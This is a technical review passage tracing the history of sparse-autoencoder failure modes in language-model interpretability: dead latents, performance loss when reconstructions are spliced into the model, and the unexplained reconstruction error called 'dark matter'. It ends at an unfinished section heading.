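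All useless latents are under the same pressure and can draw on the same weakly active neurons, so their encoder directions converge. Their decoder directions stay random because training has hardly changed them. On this account both sides were partly right, since the direction depended on a real property of the language model but the cluster came from training. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the cluster was just another case of the L1 penalty "killing off features before they find a useful direction".

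The notes were also blunter than the October paper about how much this mattered. They reported that most latents in very wide SAEs had ended up in the ultralow cluster, which created "a barrier to scaling".

By then the team had a second remedy, ghost gradients, which Anthropic had described in January. This method gives dead latents an artificial gradient. After the normal reconstruction, the SAE makes a second pass using only latents that have not activated for 2 million tokens, with an exponential function in place of the ReLU. The exponential's value and slope are always positive, so a gradient can reach these latents. The procedure scales the second output to half the length of the reconstruction error, and an extra loss term penalises the difference between the two. Training can then move the dead latents towards whatever the live ones have failed to reconstruct.

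Ghost gradients roughly doubled the compute needed to train the SAE. Adam Jermyn and Templeton thought this was often worthwhile, because they had found that the dead share grows with dictionary size and can easily exceed 50% in very large SAEs, even with resampling. If half the latents are going to die, the same compute could instead train a dictionary half the size with ghost gradients. Their finding was the clearest published measurement of the defect so far.

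The remedy, ghost gradients, did not last. In February Tom Conerly reported a bug that had applied ghost gradients to every latent at the start of training, and fixing it made the results worse. Conerly added that the method had helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in first tests on larger ones. In March Anthropic reported that several of its earlier improvements no longer helped noticeably, because other changes and bug fixes had superseded them.

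Anthropic's April notes described the new training method, which used neither resampling nor ghost gradients. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. Each latent's encoder weights started as a copy of its decoder direction, so that the latent would respond to roughly the same direction it added to the reconstruction. The L1 coefficient started at zero and rose to its full value over the first 5% of training. It isn't clear from the notes which change kept the latents from dying, but the gradual penalty fits February's diagnosis well, since it gives each latent some time to become useful before the full penalty on activation applies.

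### The return at scale

A month later, dead latents reappeared in the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, and the reported share rose steeply with SAE size. Gao and colleagues also counted a latent as dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens, so the figures for their SAE on GPT-4 are fairly comparable, though the models and methods differ.

| SAE | Latents | Dead | Living latents |
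|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues, small | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Templeton and colleagues, medium | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Templeton and colleagues, large | 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |
| Gao and colleagues | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

The largest of Anthropic's dictionaries had eight times as many latents as the medium one but only about four times as many live ones. The 35% figure is the hardest to reconcile with April's notes, in which the team reported no trouble at a few million latents. Claude 3 Sonnet may have been a harder case than the models in those tests, or the team may have judged success by the loss, which kept falling as dictionaries grew. Either way, a recipe that had nearly eliminated dead latents in one setting failed to do so in another. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents.

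Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they used no countermeasure, even though their TopK design has no L1 penalty. The penalty therefore cannot be the only cause of dead latents. In a TopK autoencoder, a latent that is never among the k largest on any token gets no gradient, whatever its weighted sum.

They used two countermeasures. One was to start each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, as Anthropic had also begun to do. The other was an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which works much like ghost gradients but is simpler and cheaper. It picks the dead latents with the largest values on each token, typically 512 of them, and uses them alone to build an estimate ê of the reconstruction error e. The total loss becomes

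‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

with α typically 1/32. Dead latents now compete only with one another, so some of them always receive a gradient. The extra cost is about 10%, compared with roughly 100% for ghost gradients. With both countermeasures, OpenAI's dictionary had more living latents than an Anthropic dictionary twice its size.

Auxiliary losses of this kind became standard, and they often work very well. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applied SAEs to text embeddings, the lists of numbers that search systems use to compare documents. An SAE on Google's Gemini embeddings had 9,216 latents, and about 2,713 of them were dead when 64 could be active at once. Adding the auxiliary loss reduced the number of dead latents to about 38. Allowing 256 active latents without the auxiliary loss reduced it to about 374, as expected if latents die because others are chosen to be active instead.

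Latents still tend to die without the auxiliary loss. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) switched this loss off as a stress test, and 54% to 69% of latents were dead in three layers of Gemma 2 2B after training on 50 million tokens. In the same test, at most 0.1% were dead with an encoder that scored latents by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and not their length. The improvement was smaller in another set of runs, where the share of dead latents in one layer fell only from 83% to 72%.

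The auxiliary loss fails on some models. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained identical SAEs with the same auxiliary loss on GPT-2 and on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3. The paper traces the difference to activation dimensions that are far from zero on every input. A latent whose starting direction points the same way as this constant offset is active almost all the time, and one that points the opposite way is dead before training begins. Dead latents can revive as the SAE learns to subtract the offset, but this takes longer when the offset is larger. In the worst cases, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

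### A warning about the method, or a fault in training?

The evidence mostly suggests that dead latents come from a fault in training. On the Gemini embeddings, the dead share fell from 29% to under 1% with the same data and dictionary size. The rescued latents were also useful, at least in language models. Resampling lowered the loss for Bricken and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues found that dead latents made reconstruction substantially worse. Even the AlphaFold3 result points to the starting weights and the offset in the data, rather than a flaw in the idea of a sparse dictionary.

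This also undermines the 2022 hope that dead latents would show when a dictionary was big enough. If a change in the training loss can revive nearly all of them, their number is weak evidence of how many features a language model has. The idea may still hold for simpler systems. *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026) studied networks trained by reinforcement learning on a toy problem, and suggested that a high dead count might mean that more live latents would not help.

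But dead latents did give researchers reason to expect that larger dictionaries would waste more compute. Results public by January 2024 showed that the share of dead latents rose with dictionary size, four months before Anthropic published a dictionary in which most latents were dead. Dead latents also showed that minimising the SAE's own loss does not guarantee that training will use the whole dictionary, so researchers had to add a separate loss term to make it do so.

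That term rewards dead latents for reducing the leftover error but doesn't require them to mean anything. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on large artificial datasets, found that latents still died in very sparse SAEs despite an auxiliary loss. Many of them were activating, but too rarely for the test to detect, like the ultralow latents of 2023. A low dead count shows that most of a dictionary is in use, but more than half of Nanda's SAE was useless even though it had no dead latents.

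## Loss degradation when reconstructions are spliced in: measured in September 2023

An SAE can have no dead latents and still lose information that the language model uses. Researchers test for this by splicing the SAE's reconstruction into the model in place of the true activations. They then measure how much worse the model predicts the next token, which indicates how much of the information behind those predictions the SAE has dropped or distorted.

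The SAE's training loss doesn't measure this, because it treats errors in every direction alike. Suppose an activation vector has just two numbers, (10, 1), and the later layers use only the second. Reconstructing it as (8, 1) does no harm, but the squared error is 4. Training on squared error would favor a reconstruction of (10, 0), which has an error of only 1 but removes everything the later layers use.

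Researchers usually measure the damage by how much the language model's loss rises. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this over a large sample of text and state it in nats. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 25 means the average loss is the same as if the model had given the correct token a probability of 1 in 25 every time.

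### The first measurement

Cunningham and colleagues reported in the limitations section of their paper that splicing reconstructions into the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, raised its perplexity on a large public collection of text from 25 to 40. The loss rose by ln(40/25), or about 0.47 nats, which means the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token fell from 4% to 2.5%. They concluded that their dictionaries "fail to capture all the information in a layer's activations".

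These figures appear in the revision of 4 October 2023, and Cunningham and colleagues may have added them after posting the versions of 15 and 19 September. But there is evidence that they published a splicing measurement before the revision. They announced the paper in a forum post, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, which gives preliminary splicing results for GPT-2 small. A commenter there complained that the paper had no related work section and suggested several papers to cite. The October revision has such a section, which cites three of those papers. The post therefore came out between 15 September and the revision, most likely in September.

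The post answered its own heading, "Did We Find All the Features?", with "No". The researchers explained that nobody knows what a reconstruction error of 0.01 means compared with 0.0001, so they used the change in perplexity to give the error a practical meaning. Their best SAE for layer 4 of GPT-2 small used about 60 latents per token and raised perplexity by 2.6, which they considered quite small. They suggested that better-trained SAEs might close the remaining gap, or that the model might represent some features in a form that no set of directions can capture. They also worried that each additional thousand latents might only halve the remaining error, in which case no finite dictionary would be perfect.

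That SAE had a different training objective, which rewarded accurate reconstruction but also penalised any change that splicing made to the model's output. The paper proposes this approach, which later researchers called end-to-end training, as future work, so a possible remedy was published at about the same time as the defect.

### Loss recovered

A rise of 0.47 nats is hard to judge without knowing how much the layer contributes to the model's predictions. In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues therefore compared the damage from splicing with the damage from deleting the layer's activations, which means setting them all to zero. The resulting score later became known as loss recovered:

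loss recovered = (L_deleted − L_spliced) / (L_deleted − L_intact)

Each L is the language model's loss under one condition. An SAE scores 0% if its reconstructions are no better than zeros and 100% if splicing them in doesn't increase the loss.

Their main SAE, with 4,096 latents, scored 79%, meaning that splicing in its reconstructions did 21% as much damage as deleting the MLP activations. Another SAE, with 131,072 latents, scored 94.5%, but a larger dictionary takes more work to interpret.

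Bricken and colleagues told readers to take both numbers "with a significant grain of salt". They expected a long tail of rare features, with each further percentage point requiring more latents than the last, so an SAE that recovered 79% of the loss might have found far less than 79% of the features. They also doubted that every latent had a single clear meaning. They did not object to using deletion as the baseline, though that choice became the main criticism of the score once researchers applied the score to the residual stream.

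Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats when intact, 3 with an SAE spliced in, and 13 with its activations deleted. The SAE recovers 10 of the 11 nats that deletion adds, so it scores 91%, even though it raises the model's perplexity from about 7 to about 20. An excellent SAE that raised the loss by only 0.1 nats would score 99%, so excellent and very poor SAEs can both score in the top tenth of the scale.

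The baseline is much easier to beat in the residual stream than in the layer that Bricken and colleagues studied. Deleting the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer leaves its attention part working, so the model can still make some sensible predictions. Deleting the residual stream halfway through a deep model removes everything the model has computed about the text so far, so almost any reconstruction does better. If deletion left Pythia-70M guessing evenly among about 50,000 tokens, its loss would be 10.8, and the SAE that raised its perplexity from 25 to 40 would score about 94%. This is nearly the same as Anthropic's best score, but Anthropic measured its score against a much stronger baseline.

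Bricken and colleagues also described a stricter test that would check both the latents and their explanations. Someone would write an explanation of each latent, use the explanations to predict when the latents activate, and splice in a reconstruction built from those predictions. They estimated that using a large language model to make the predictions for 100,000 latents would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a single passage of 4,096 tokens.

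In June 2024 Gao and colleagues tried a version of this test that needed little compute on GPT-2 small, using short token patterns with wildcards as explanations. The patterns preserved more of the model's performance than a baseline based only on which token tends to follow which. Larger and sparser SAEs did better on this test. Sparser SAEs usually do worse in ordinary splicing, but their latents are easier to explain. So people may understand less of the model from an SAE with a better splicing score.

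### An argument over 0.3 nats

In February 2024 Joseph Bloom released SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 small's residual stream, each with about 25,000 latents. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) described their reconstruction performance as "fairly good". GPT-2 small's loss is normally about 3.3, and it stayed below 3.6 with any one of the SAEs spliced in.

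One commenter replied that an increase of 0.3 seemed substantial. It was roughly the difference in loss between the Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters on the text used to train them. The commenter also pointed out that this increase came from a single SAE. Tracing a computation through the whole model would require SAEs at many layers at once, and their errors might add up or compound.

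Another participant guessed that the comparison was about right, but noted that GPT-2 and Pythia divide text into tokens differently and that the two losses came from different text. There was also no smaller GPT-2 for a fairer comparison. Bloom welcomed the criticism and proposed calling the scores good "as compared to our previous results". Bloom had not yet tried splicing in more than one SAE at once, but had seen errors from early layers spread to later ones.

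One participant in the discussion then argued that the drop matters if researchers want SAEs to account for everything a model does, but much less if they want to explain one narrow task, monitor a model or steer it. A latent that reliably detects deception would be useful even if splicing in the whole SAE made the model write worse.

The first commenter answered that success on narrow tasks proves little, because almost any method can reconstruct activations perfectly if the data are narrow enough. With only one fixed input, the activation vector never changes, so a single latent pointing in its direction reconstructs it exactly and explains nothing. A model presumably reuses general algorithms across many tasks. An SAE that works on each task separately but fails on ordinary text may have missed those algorithms, and predictions based on its latents could fail in new situations. The other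 participant wasn't convinced that models work this way. Models might get their abilities from a huge number of crude rules, and explanations of narrow tasks can still pass tests on new examples.

A small experiment from the same discussion partly supports both views. An attention head attended to the name "Mary" and not to "John". The experimenter rebuilt the residual stream from only its most active latents, and three were enough to preserve this behaviour. When "Martha" replaced "John", the head needed more latents to keep attending to "Mary". A few strong latents can therefore be enough for an easy distinction, but finer distinctions depend on weaker latents, which a very sparse SAE is more likely to drop.

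I expect the loss increase to matter most to people who use SAEs to reverse-engineer a model, because they need the reconstruction to stand in for the model's own activations. People who want a detector can test it directly.

### Are the errors worse than random ones?

An imperfect reconstruction unavoidably does some damage, so Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, posted on 29 March 2024, tested whether SAE errors do more harm than other errors of the same size. The test used Bloom's SAEs and 2 million tokens of text in 128-token passages. For each token, Gurnee picked a random point as far from the true activation vector as the SAE's reconstruction was. Splicing in this point instead of the reconstruction showed how much damage an error of that size does when its direction is arbitrary.

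Gurnee's main measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's whole set of predictions before and after splicing:

KL = Σ P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t))

The sum is over every possible next token t, where P(t) is the probability the intact model gives t and Q(t) is the probability after splicing. The result is zero only if the two sets of predictions are identical. KL can therefore be above zero even when the loss hasn't changed. If a model gives the correct token a 30% chance both before and after splicing, its loss on that token stays the same even if the probabilities of all the other tokens have changed.

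In the residual stream, the SAE reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points, depending on the layer, and raised the loss 2 to 4 times as much. The whole distribution had shifted, so these averages were not the result of a few extreme tokens. Gurnee also ruled out the SAE's tendency to set activations too low as the cause.

Another possibility was that SAE errors on neighbouring tokens, unlike random errors, resemble one another and accumulate. Gurnee tested this by changing only the 32nd token in each of 16,000 passages and following the predictions for the next 16 tokens. The damage was smaller overall, but at the changed token the SAE still did more than twice as much as random noise. Gurnee also compared the reconstructions of individual tokens with 500 random points each. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as the random points, but many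 others did far more. Tokens with damaging reconstructions at one layer tended to have them at other layers too, but these tokens had no obvious pattern and were no rarer than the rest.

The gap was smaller for SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, at 0.9 to 1.7 times the damage from random perturbations. Gurnee had expected this, because replacing one layer's contribution is a much smaller intervention than replacing the running total of all earlier layers.

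Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, so reducing the reconstruction error further might not make them more faithful to the model. He had no firm explanation and asked others to replicate the result. One commenter reported that the first attention layer of GPT-2 small was unusually fragile, since random noise did great damage there, and suggested that SAE errors might do less damage than random noise when reconstructions are poor and more when they are close. Another questioned whether an SAE should reproduce every detail of a model's predictions, since some of the differences might be noise that doesn't need explaining.

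Later work suggests that much of the gap came from the choice of random noise. The residual stream in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and random noise spreads thinly over all of them, including many that barely affect the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gives more evidence that the model is less sensitive to random directions than to changes that move its activations towards other real activations. If SAE errors lie partly along directions that real activations use, we would expect them to do more damage than Gurnee's noise.

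*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* tested this in October 2024 with a better baseline of random directions that reflect how real activations vary. It scaled each error to many lengths and measured the KL divergence at each. For ordinary SAEs, the curves were close to those of the new baseline. Gurnee's measurements are still valid, but they no longer show that SAE errors are unusually harmful compared with realistic changes to the activations.

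The same paper found a different pattern for SAEs trained end to end. Their reconstructions are usually further from the true activations, yet splicing them in changes the output little. When the researchers lengthened the errors, the damage stayed low until a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. End-to-end training evidently produces errors in directions that the model tolerates if the errors aren't too long. Low damage from splicing therefore doesn't imply an accurate reconstruction.

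### Damage measured in lost compute

In June 2024 Gao and colleagues proposed a more intuitive way to measure the degradation, by how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as the spliced model. With their 16-million-latent SAE spliced in at one layer, GPT-4 had the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The same SAE scored 98.2% on loss recovered. Gao and colleagues reported this score only in a footnote, "for completeness", because deleting the residual stream does so much damage that even a very poor reconstruction can score well.

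Both numbers can be true because a language model's loss falls slowly as training compute grows. As an invented example, suppose tenfold more compute lowers a model's loss by 10%. A model with a loss of 2.0 would then have had a loss of about 2.22 with a tenth of the compute. If splicing in the SAE's reconstructions raises the loss to 2.22, and deleting the activations would raise it to 13, loss recovered is 98%, even though the loss has risen as much as it would from cutting training compute by 90%.

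The compute measure also accounts for improvements getting harder as loss falls. Going from a loss of 2.0 to 1.5 takes far more compute than going from 5.0 to 4.5, so a half-nat increase in loss is worse in a strong model than in a weak one. But the measure requires a reliable curve of loss against compute for the model. OpenAI had a series of smaller models built like GPT-4, while most outside researchers have nothing comparable for the models they study. The measure also doesn't show which abilities the spliced model has lost. A model with GPT-4's architecture and a tenth of its training may fail on different questions from a spliced GPT-4 with the same loss.

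Gao and colleagues' results partly address Gurnee's worry that better reconstruction might not help. When they held the number of active latents fixed and enlarged the dictionary, the increase in loss from splicing fell smoothly as reconstruction error fell. But at the same reconstruction error, their TopK SAEs raised the loss less than the other kinds of SAE they tested. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor way to choose between SAE designs, though it is a fair guide to progress within one.

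By September 2024, researchers were routinely reporting splicing damage. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) gives the rise in loss and the KL divergence at each layer, measured over a million tokens, and compares the rise in loss with results from four earlier papers. Reporting the rise itself avoids the problem with the deletion baseline, although readers must still judge how serious a given rise is.

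OpenAI's 10% figure describes one SAE from June 2024, and later designs may do better. But *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a blog post from February 2026, still reports a mismatch between how well TopK SAEs reconstruct activations and how well the model performs when their output replaces the residual stream. The post cautions that these results are not evidence of a hard ceiling on interpretability.

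The mismatch also occurs outside SAEs. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) replaced the MLP blocks of several models with linear functions. In a Llama model, the replacement for the first block accounted for 96% of the variance in the block's output but raised perplexity by 76. The replacement for a slightly later block accounted for 98% but still raised perplexity by 40. Adding nonlinear terms to the first replacement barely improved the fit but cut the rise in perplexity from 76 to 43. Early blocks were especially sensitive because every later layer builds on what they add to the residual stream.

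## Unexplained reconstruction error, or "dark matter": noted in 2023, taken apart in October 2024

Splicing shows how much an SAE's reconstruction errors harm the language model's predictions. Researchers can also study the errors themselves, which they can measure without running the rest of the model. For each token, the error e = x − x̂ is a vector with the same number of dimensions as the activation vector x. Researchers usually measure the error's size by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the average squared length of e divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. A perfect SAE would have an FVU of 0, and one that always output the mean activation would have an FVU of 1.

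The size of the error e is only a rough guide to the harm it does, since Gurnee and others found that errors of the same length can do very different amounts of harm. But even a fairly harmless error matters to anyone who wants a full account of a model, because e is the part of the model's internal state that the latents leave out.

Part of an activation can be missing from the reconstruction for at least four reasons. The dictionary may have no latent for a feature, perhaps because the feature is too rare. The L1 penalty may make latents activate too weakly, which researchers call shrinkage. The encoder may choose the wrong latents or the wrong strengths, even when the dictionary contains the right directions. And part of the activation may not be a sparse sum of directions at all, such as noise spread over every dimension. Larger dictionaries, new penalties and better encoders could each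 fix one of the first three problems, but they would do little about the fourth. Whether the error was temporary or a limit of the method therefore depends on the mix of causes.

The encoder's weakness is the least obvious of these. It computes each latent's activation in a single step, regardless of which other latents are active. Suppose two latents have directions 60 degrees apart and only one of them should be active, at strength 1. The input then also measures 0.5 along the other latent's direction. To stay inactive, the other latent needs a threshold of at least 0.5, and it will then fail to activate when its own feature is weak. A slower algorithm could compare the two latents and find that one accounts for the whole input. According to the theory reviewed in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a single linear map that can read back any combination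 of k active features needs nearly k² dimensions, but a search for a sparse solution can succeed with a number roughly proportional to k. An SAE's encoder, a linear map followed by a threshold, probably falls in between.

In December 2022, Conjecture listed irreducible background noise as one possible reason why its language-model results looked different from its results on artificial data. In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues observed that some reconstruction error remained, and they suspected that it came from both missing features and features that no set of directions could capture. Neither group examined what the error consisted of.

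### Shrinkage

Shrinkage was the first cause researchers isolated. In the example from the comments under Conjecture's post, an SAE with one latent gives 1.5 when it should give 2, because a = 1.5 minimises the loss (2 − a)² + a. More generally, if the right activation is g and the penalty has weight λ, the loss is lowest at a = g − λ/2. The penalty therefore lowers every activation by the same amount, stopping at 0. With λ = 1, an activation that should be 10 becomes 9.5, and one that should be 0.4 becomes 0.

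Statisticians had known about this bias for decades. In 1996 Robert Tibshirani introduced the lasso ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator"), a form of linear regression with an L1 penalty. Work on the lasso isn't about SAEs, so it doesn't count as a first report, but a statistician reading the SAE loss in 2023 could have predicted the problem.

Sharkey made that prediction for SAEs in a comment that seems to have been part of the forum's review of its 2022 posts. The voting results of that review came out on 2 February 2024, so the comment probably dates from between October 2023 and January 2024. Wright (2024), working under Sharkey's mentorship, published the first measurement on 16 February in *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*. The post is now titled *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, and later papers credit it to both of them.

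Wright trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on the residual stream after each of the six layers of Pythia-70M. With Wright's settings, the formula predicts that every activation will be about 0.51 too low. The reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the true activations in the first five layers, and 99.5% as long in the last.

This comparison probably overstates shrinkage, because missing features also make reconstructions shorter. Suppose the true activation is (3, 4) and the SAE has a latent only for the first number. Its reconstruction is (3, 0), which is 60% of the right length even though the latent's activation is exactly right.

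Wright's repair gives a better idea of how much shrinkage mattered. It multiplied each latent's activation by a new scaling factor and trained these factors without a sparsity penalty, leaving the rest of the SAE unchanged. This removed 6% of the squared error and 16% of the rise in perplexity from splicing in the SAE. Retraining the decoder as well removed 9% and 24%. Retraining the encoder was not an option, because far more latents became active without the penalty. Shrinkage evidently raised perplexity more than its share of the squared error suggests, but over 90% of the squared error remained after the repair.

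The simple theory also failed one of its tests. It predicts that a latent's shrinkage doesn't depend on how often it activates, but latents that activated often needed more scaling up than rare ones, even after Wright accounted for how strongly they activated.

Anthropic's team had been working on the same problem. Its February 2024 notes on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the team's online journal, described trying a penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off as activations grow and so shrinks strong ones less. The team set the idea aside but welcomed Wright's result, and it still thought that solving shrinkage would probably be important for recovering more of the loss.

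Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues published a more thorough solution in April 2024, in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They pointed out that an SAE's encoder has two jobs, deciding which latents are active and estimating how strongly, and that the L1 penalty helps with the first but biases the second. A Gated SAE therefore computes two weighted sums for each latent. One is a gate, which turns the latent on if the sum is above zero, and the other sets the latent's activation when it is on. The two sums use the same input weights, apart from a scaling factor and an offset for each latent, and the penalty applies only to the gate. Because an on/off switch passes no gradient, an extra loss term trains the gate's sums to reconstruct the model's activations alone, using a frozen copy of the decoder.

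To measure shrinkage, Rajamanoharan and colleagues calculated the factor by which an SAE's reconstructions must be multiplied to minimise the squared error. Unlike a comparison of lengths, this measure correctly finds no shrinkage in the example above, because no rescaling of (3, 0) brings it closer to (3, 4). Reconstructions from ordinary SAEs needed scaling up, especially when the L1 coefficient was higher, while those from Gated SAEs needed almost no scaling. At many of the sites tested, in models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs also needed only half as many active latents to recover the same share of the loss. The ordinary SAEs in this comparison had 50% more latents, to make up for the extra compute used to train Gated SAEs.

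However, most of that improvement didn't come from fixing shrinkage. In one test, the researchers froze an ordinary SAE's directions and trained only a new scale and offset for each latent's activation. This removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the full Gated SAE's improvement. The L1 penalty had evidently also led ordinary SAEs to learn worse directions, which rescaling can't fix. By the end of April 2024, researchers had a good remedy for shrinkage and two pieces of evidence that shrinkage caused only a small part of the error.

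### Error nodes

While some researchers were trying to reduce the error, others had to decide what to do with it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (March 2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues wanted to trace which latents in Pythia-70M cause a given behaviour, such as following "The teachers" with "are" instead of "is". They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. They defined a latent's effect as how much the relative probabilities of "is" and "are" would change if, while the model processed "The teacher", the latent had the activation it has for "The teachers". They used gradients to estimate this for all the latents without testing each one separately.

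Their reconstructions left 1% to 15% of the variance unexplained, which they called "relatively significant". They treated this error as a component of the model, which kept its effects in their account. Each circuit diagram shows latents as rectangles and errors as triangles, and an error's effect on the output can be measured like a latent's. The effects then add up correctly, but each triangle stands for a vector of 512 numbers that nobody has interpreted.

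Circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Marks and colleagues thought this comparison was unfair to neurons, because a single error node can carry so much information, so they also ran the circuits without error nodes. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and lowered the best performance any circuit could reach, though removing those for attention and MLP outputs had a smaller effect. An SAE could therefore explain at least 85% of the variance and still omit information the model badly needed for a task as simple as subject-verb agreement.

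They also noticed that error nodes seemed to account for less of the total effect in circuits built from better SAEs, and suggested using that share to measure an SAE's quality. Other researchers also began giving errors their own nodes. In November 2024, for example, *Decoding Dark Matter* used the same method to study bias in a classifier.

### Two meanings of "dark matter"

In June 2024 Gao and colleagues found a sign that some of the error might be permanent. As they enlarged their dictionaries, the error fell along a curve that fitted best with a constant term:

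error = A·m^(−α) + E

Here m is the number of latents, and A, α and E are fitted constants. As m grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but E stays. They speculated that E might come from a part of the activations with denser structure than SAE latents can capture, such as random noise. A fitted curve is only modest evidence about dictionaries far larger than any in the data, but it gave a specific reason to doubt that scaling alone would eliminate the error.

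The phrase "dark matter" seems to have entered the discussion a month later, with a different meaning. In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, Chris Olah used it for features too rare for an SAE to find. Anthropic's largest SAE had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, which suggested that the model had at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found. He thought that without a breakthrough, features below a certain frequency might be impossible to find. He compared SAEs to a telescope that shows the brightest stars first, while much of the universe may remain unobservable.

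In October 2024, Engels and colleagues gave "dark matter" its more common meaning, the variance in the activations that an SAE leaves unexplained, without citing Olah's note. The two meanings overlap, since missing features contribute to the error, but the amounts they describe can differ enormously. A billion features that are almost never active might make up most of a model's features but hardly any of its variance. Shrinkage can stop weak features from activating, but it also adds to the unexplained variance by understating stronger features that the SAE has found. Both meanings are still in use (*Decoding Dark Matter* is about rare concepts, as Olah's note was), and Shi and colleagues found the name used for several different quantities. A claim that SAEs have "a lot of dark matter" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which one the writer means.

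### Taking the error apart

The October 2024 paper studied the error itself. Its main experiments used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each. The researchers excluded the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier to reconstruct, leaving about 247,000 activation vectors. They compared many SAEs of different sizes and sparsities from Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind had released less than three months earlier.

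They first tried to predict the squared length of the error on each token from a weighted sum of the numbers in x. The prediction accounted for 86% to 95% of the variation, depending on the SAE. This is surprising because a squared length isn't normally a weighted sum of this kind. It can be, though, if the error consists of missing features that have nearly perpendicular directions and are either off or on at a fixed strength. Suppose there are two such features, with strengths 3 and 2. When both are on, the squared length is 9 + 4 = 13. Three times the reading along the first direction plus twice the reading along the second is also 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 13, and the same weights work when only one feature is on.

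Next they looked for a matrix that, multiplied by x, would predict the whole error vector. The best matrix accounted for 30% to 72% of the variance in the error. Missing features would explain this too. If an SAE reconstructs the first of two numbers perfectly and ignores the second, the error is always the second number, which a fixed matrix can extract from x. Shrinkage alone does not explain the result, although Gemma Scope's reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. An SAE that always gave 90% of x would have a perfectly predictable error of 0.1x, but the predicted error would then point the same way as x, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The actual figure was about 0.5.

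The paper calls the predictable part linear error and the remainder nonlinear error. As dictionaries grew with the number of active latents held fixed, the linear error shrank and the nonlinear error stayed about the same. The nonlinear error fell only when more latents were active. Large and small SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens. Multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a constant gave a good prediction of a larger SAE's error, so a researcher can predict where a larger SAE will do badly without training it.

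To explain these results, the researchers divided the error into three parts:

e = missing features + dense activity + introduced error

"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" proposed that the linear error is mostly missing features and dense activity, and that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error. Dense activity is whatever in the activation x is not a sparse sum of directions. Introduced error is the difference between what the learned features contribute to x and what the SAE reconstructs for them, so it comes from the SAE and not from the language model.

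They tested this on data for which they knew the answer. They took an SAE's own reconstructions, which are sparse sums of known directions, and put them through the SAE again after removing some latents and adding measured amounts of noise. Noise in the input stood in for dense activity, and noise in the output for introduced error. Their estimate of dense activity correlated at 0.98 with the input noise, and their estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the output noise. But the method failed on sums of random vectors, so it depends on the structure of the data. Real activations may or may not be similar enough to SAE reconstructions for the method to work on them.

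The evidence from real errors supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. The researchers trained separate new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear errors. If the linear error contains more undiscovered features, its SAE should do better. The linear-error SAE left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and its latents scored about five percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. These differences are small for errors that are supposed to have different origins. When the researchers added each kind of error back to the spliced reconstruction, both reduced the damage to the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear error isn't just harmless noise.

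If the SAE introduces some of the error, a better SAE should introduce less. The researchers replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower algorithm that chooses latents greedily for each activation vector, and kept the dictionary and the number of active latents the same. Total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but almost all the improvement was in the linear error. A weak encoder therefore seems to explain little of the nonlinear error, at least with that dictionary.

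They had more success with information from elsewhere in the model. The residual stream at layer 20 is the sum of the residual stream at layer 19 and the outputs of layer 20's attention and MLP. SAE reconstructions of these components predicted up to about 10% of the total error at layer 20, which could make the error nodes in circuits somewhat smaller.

### The 2025 revision and later work

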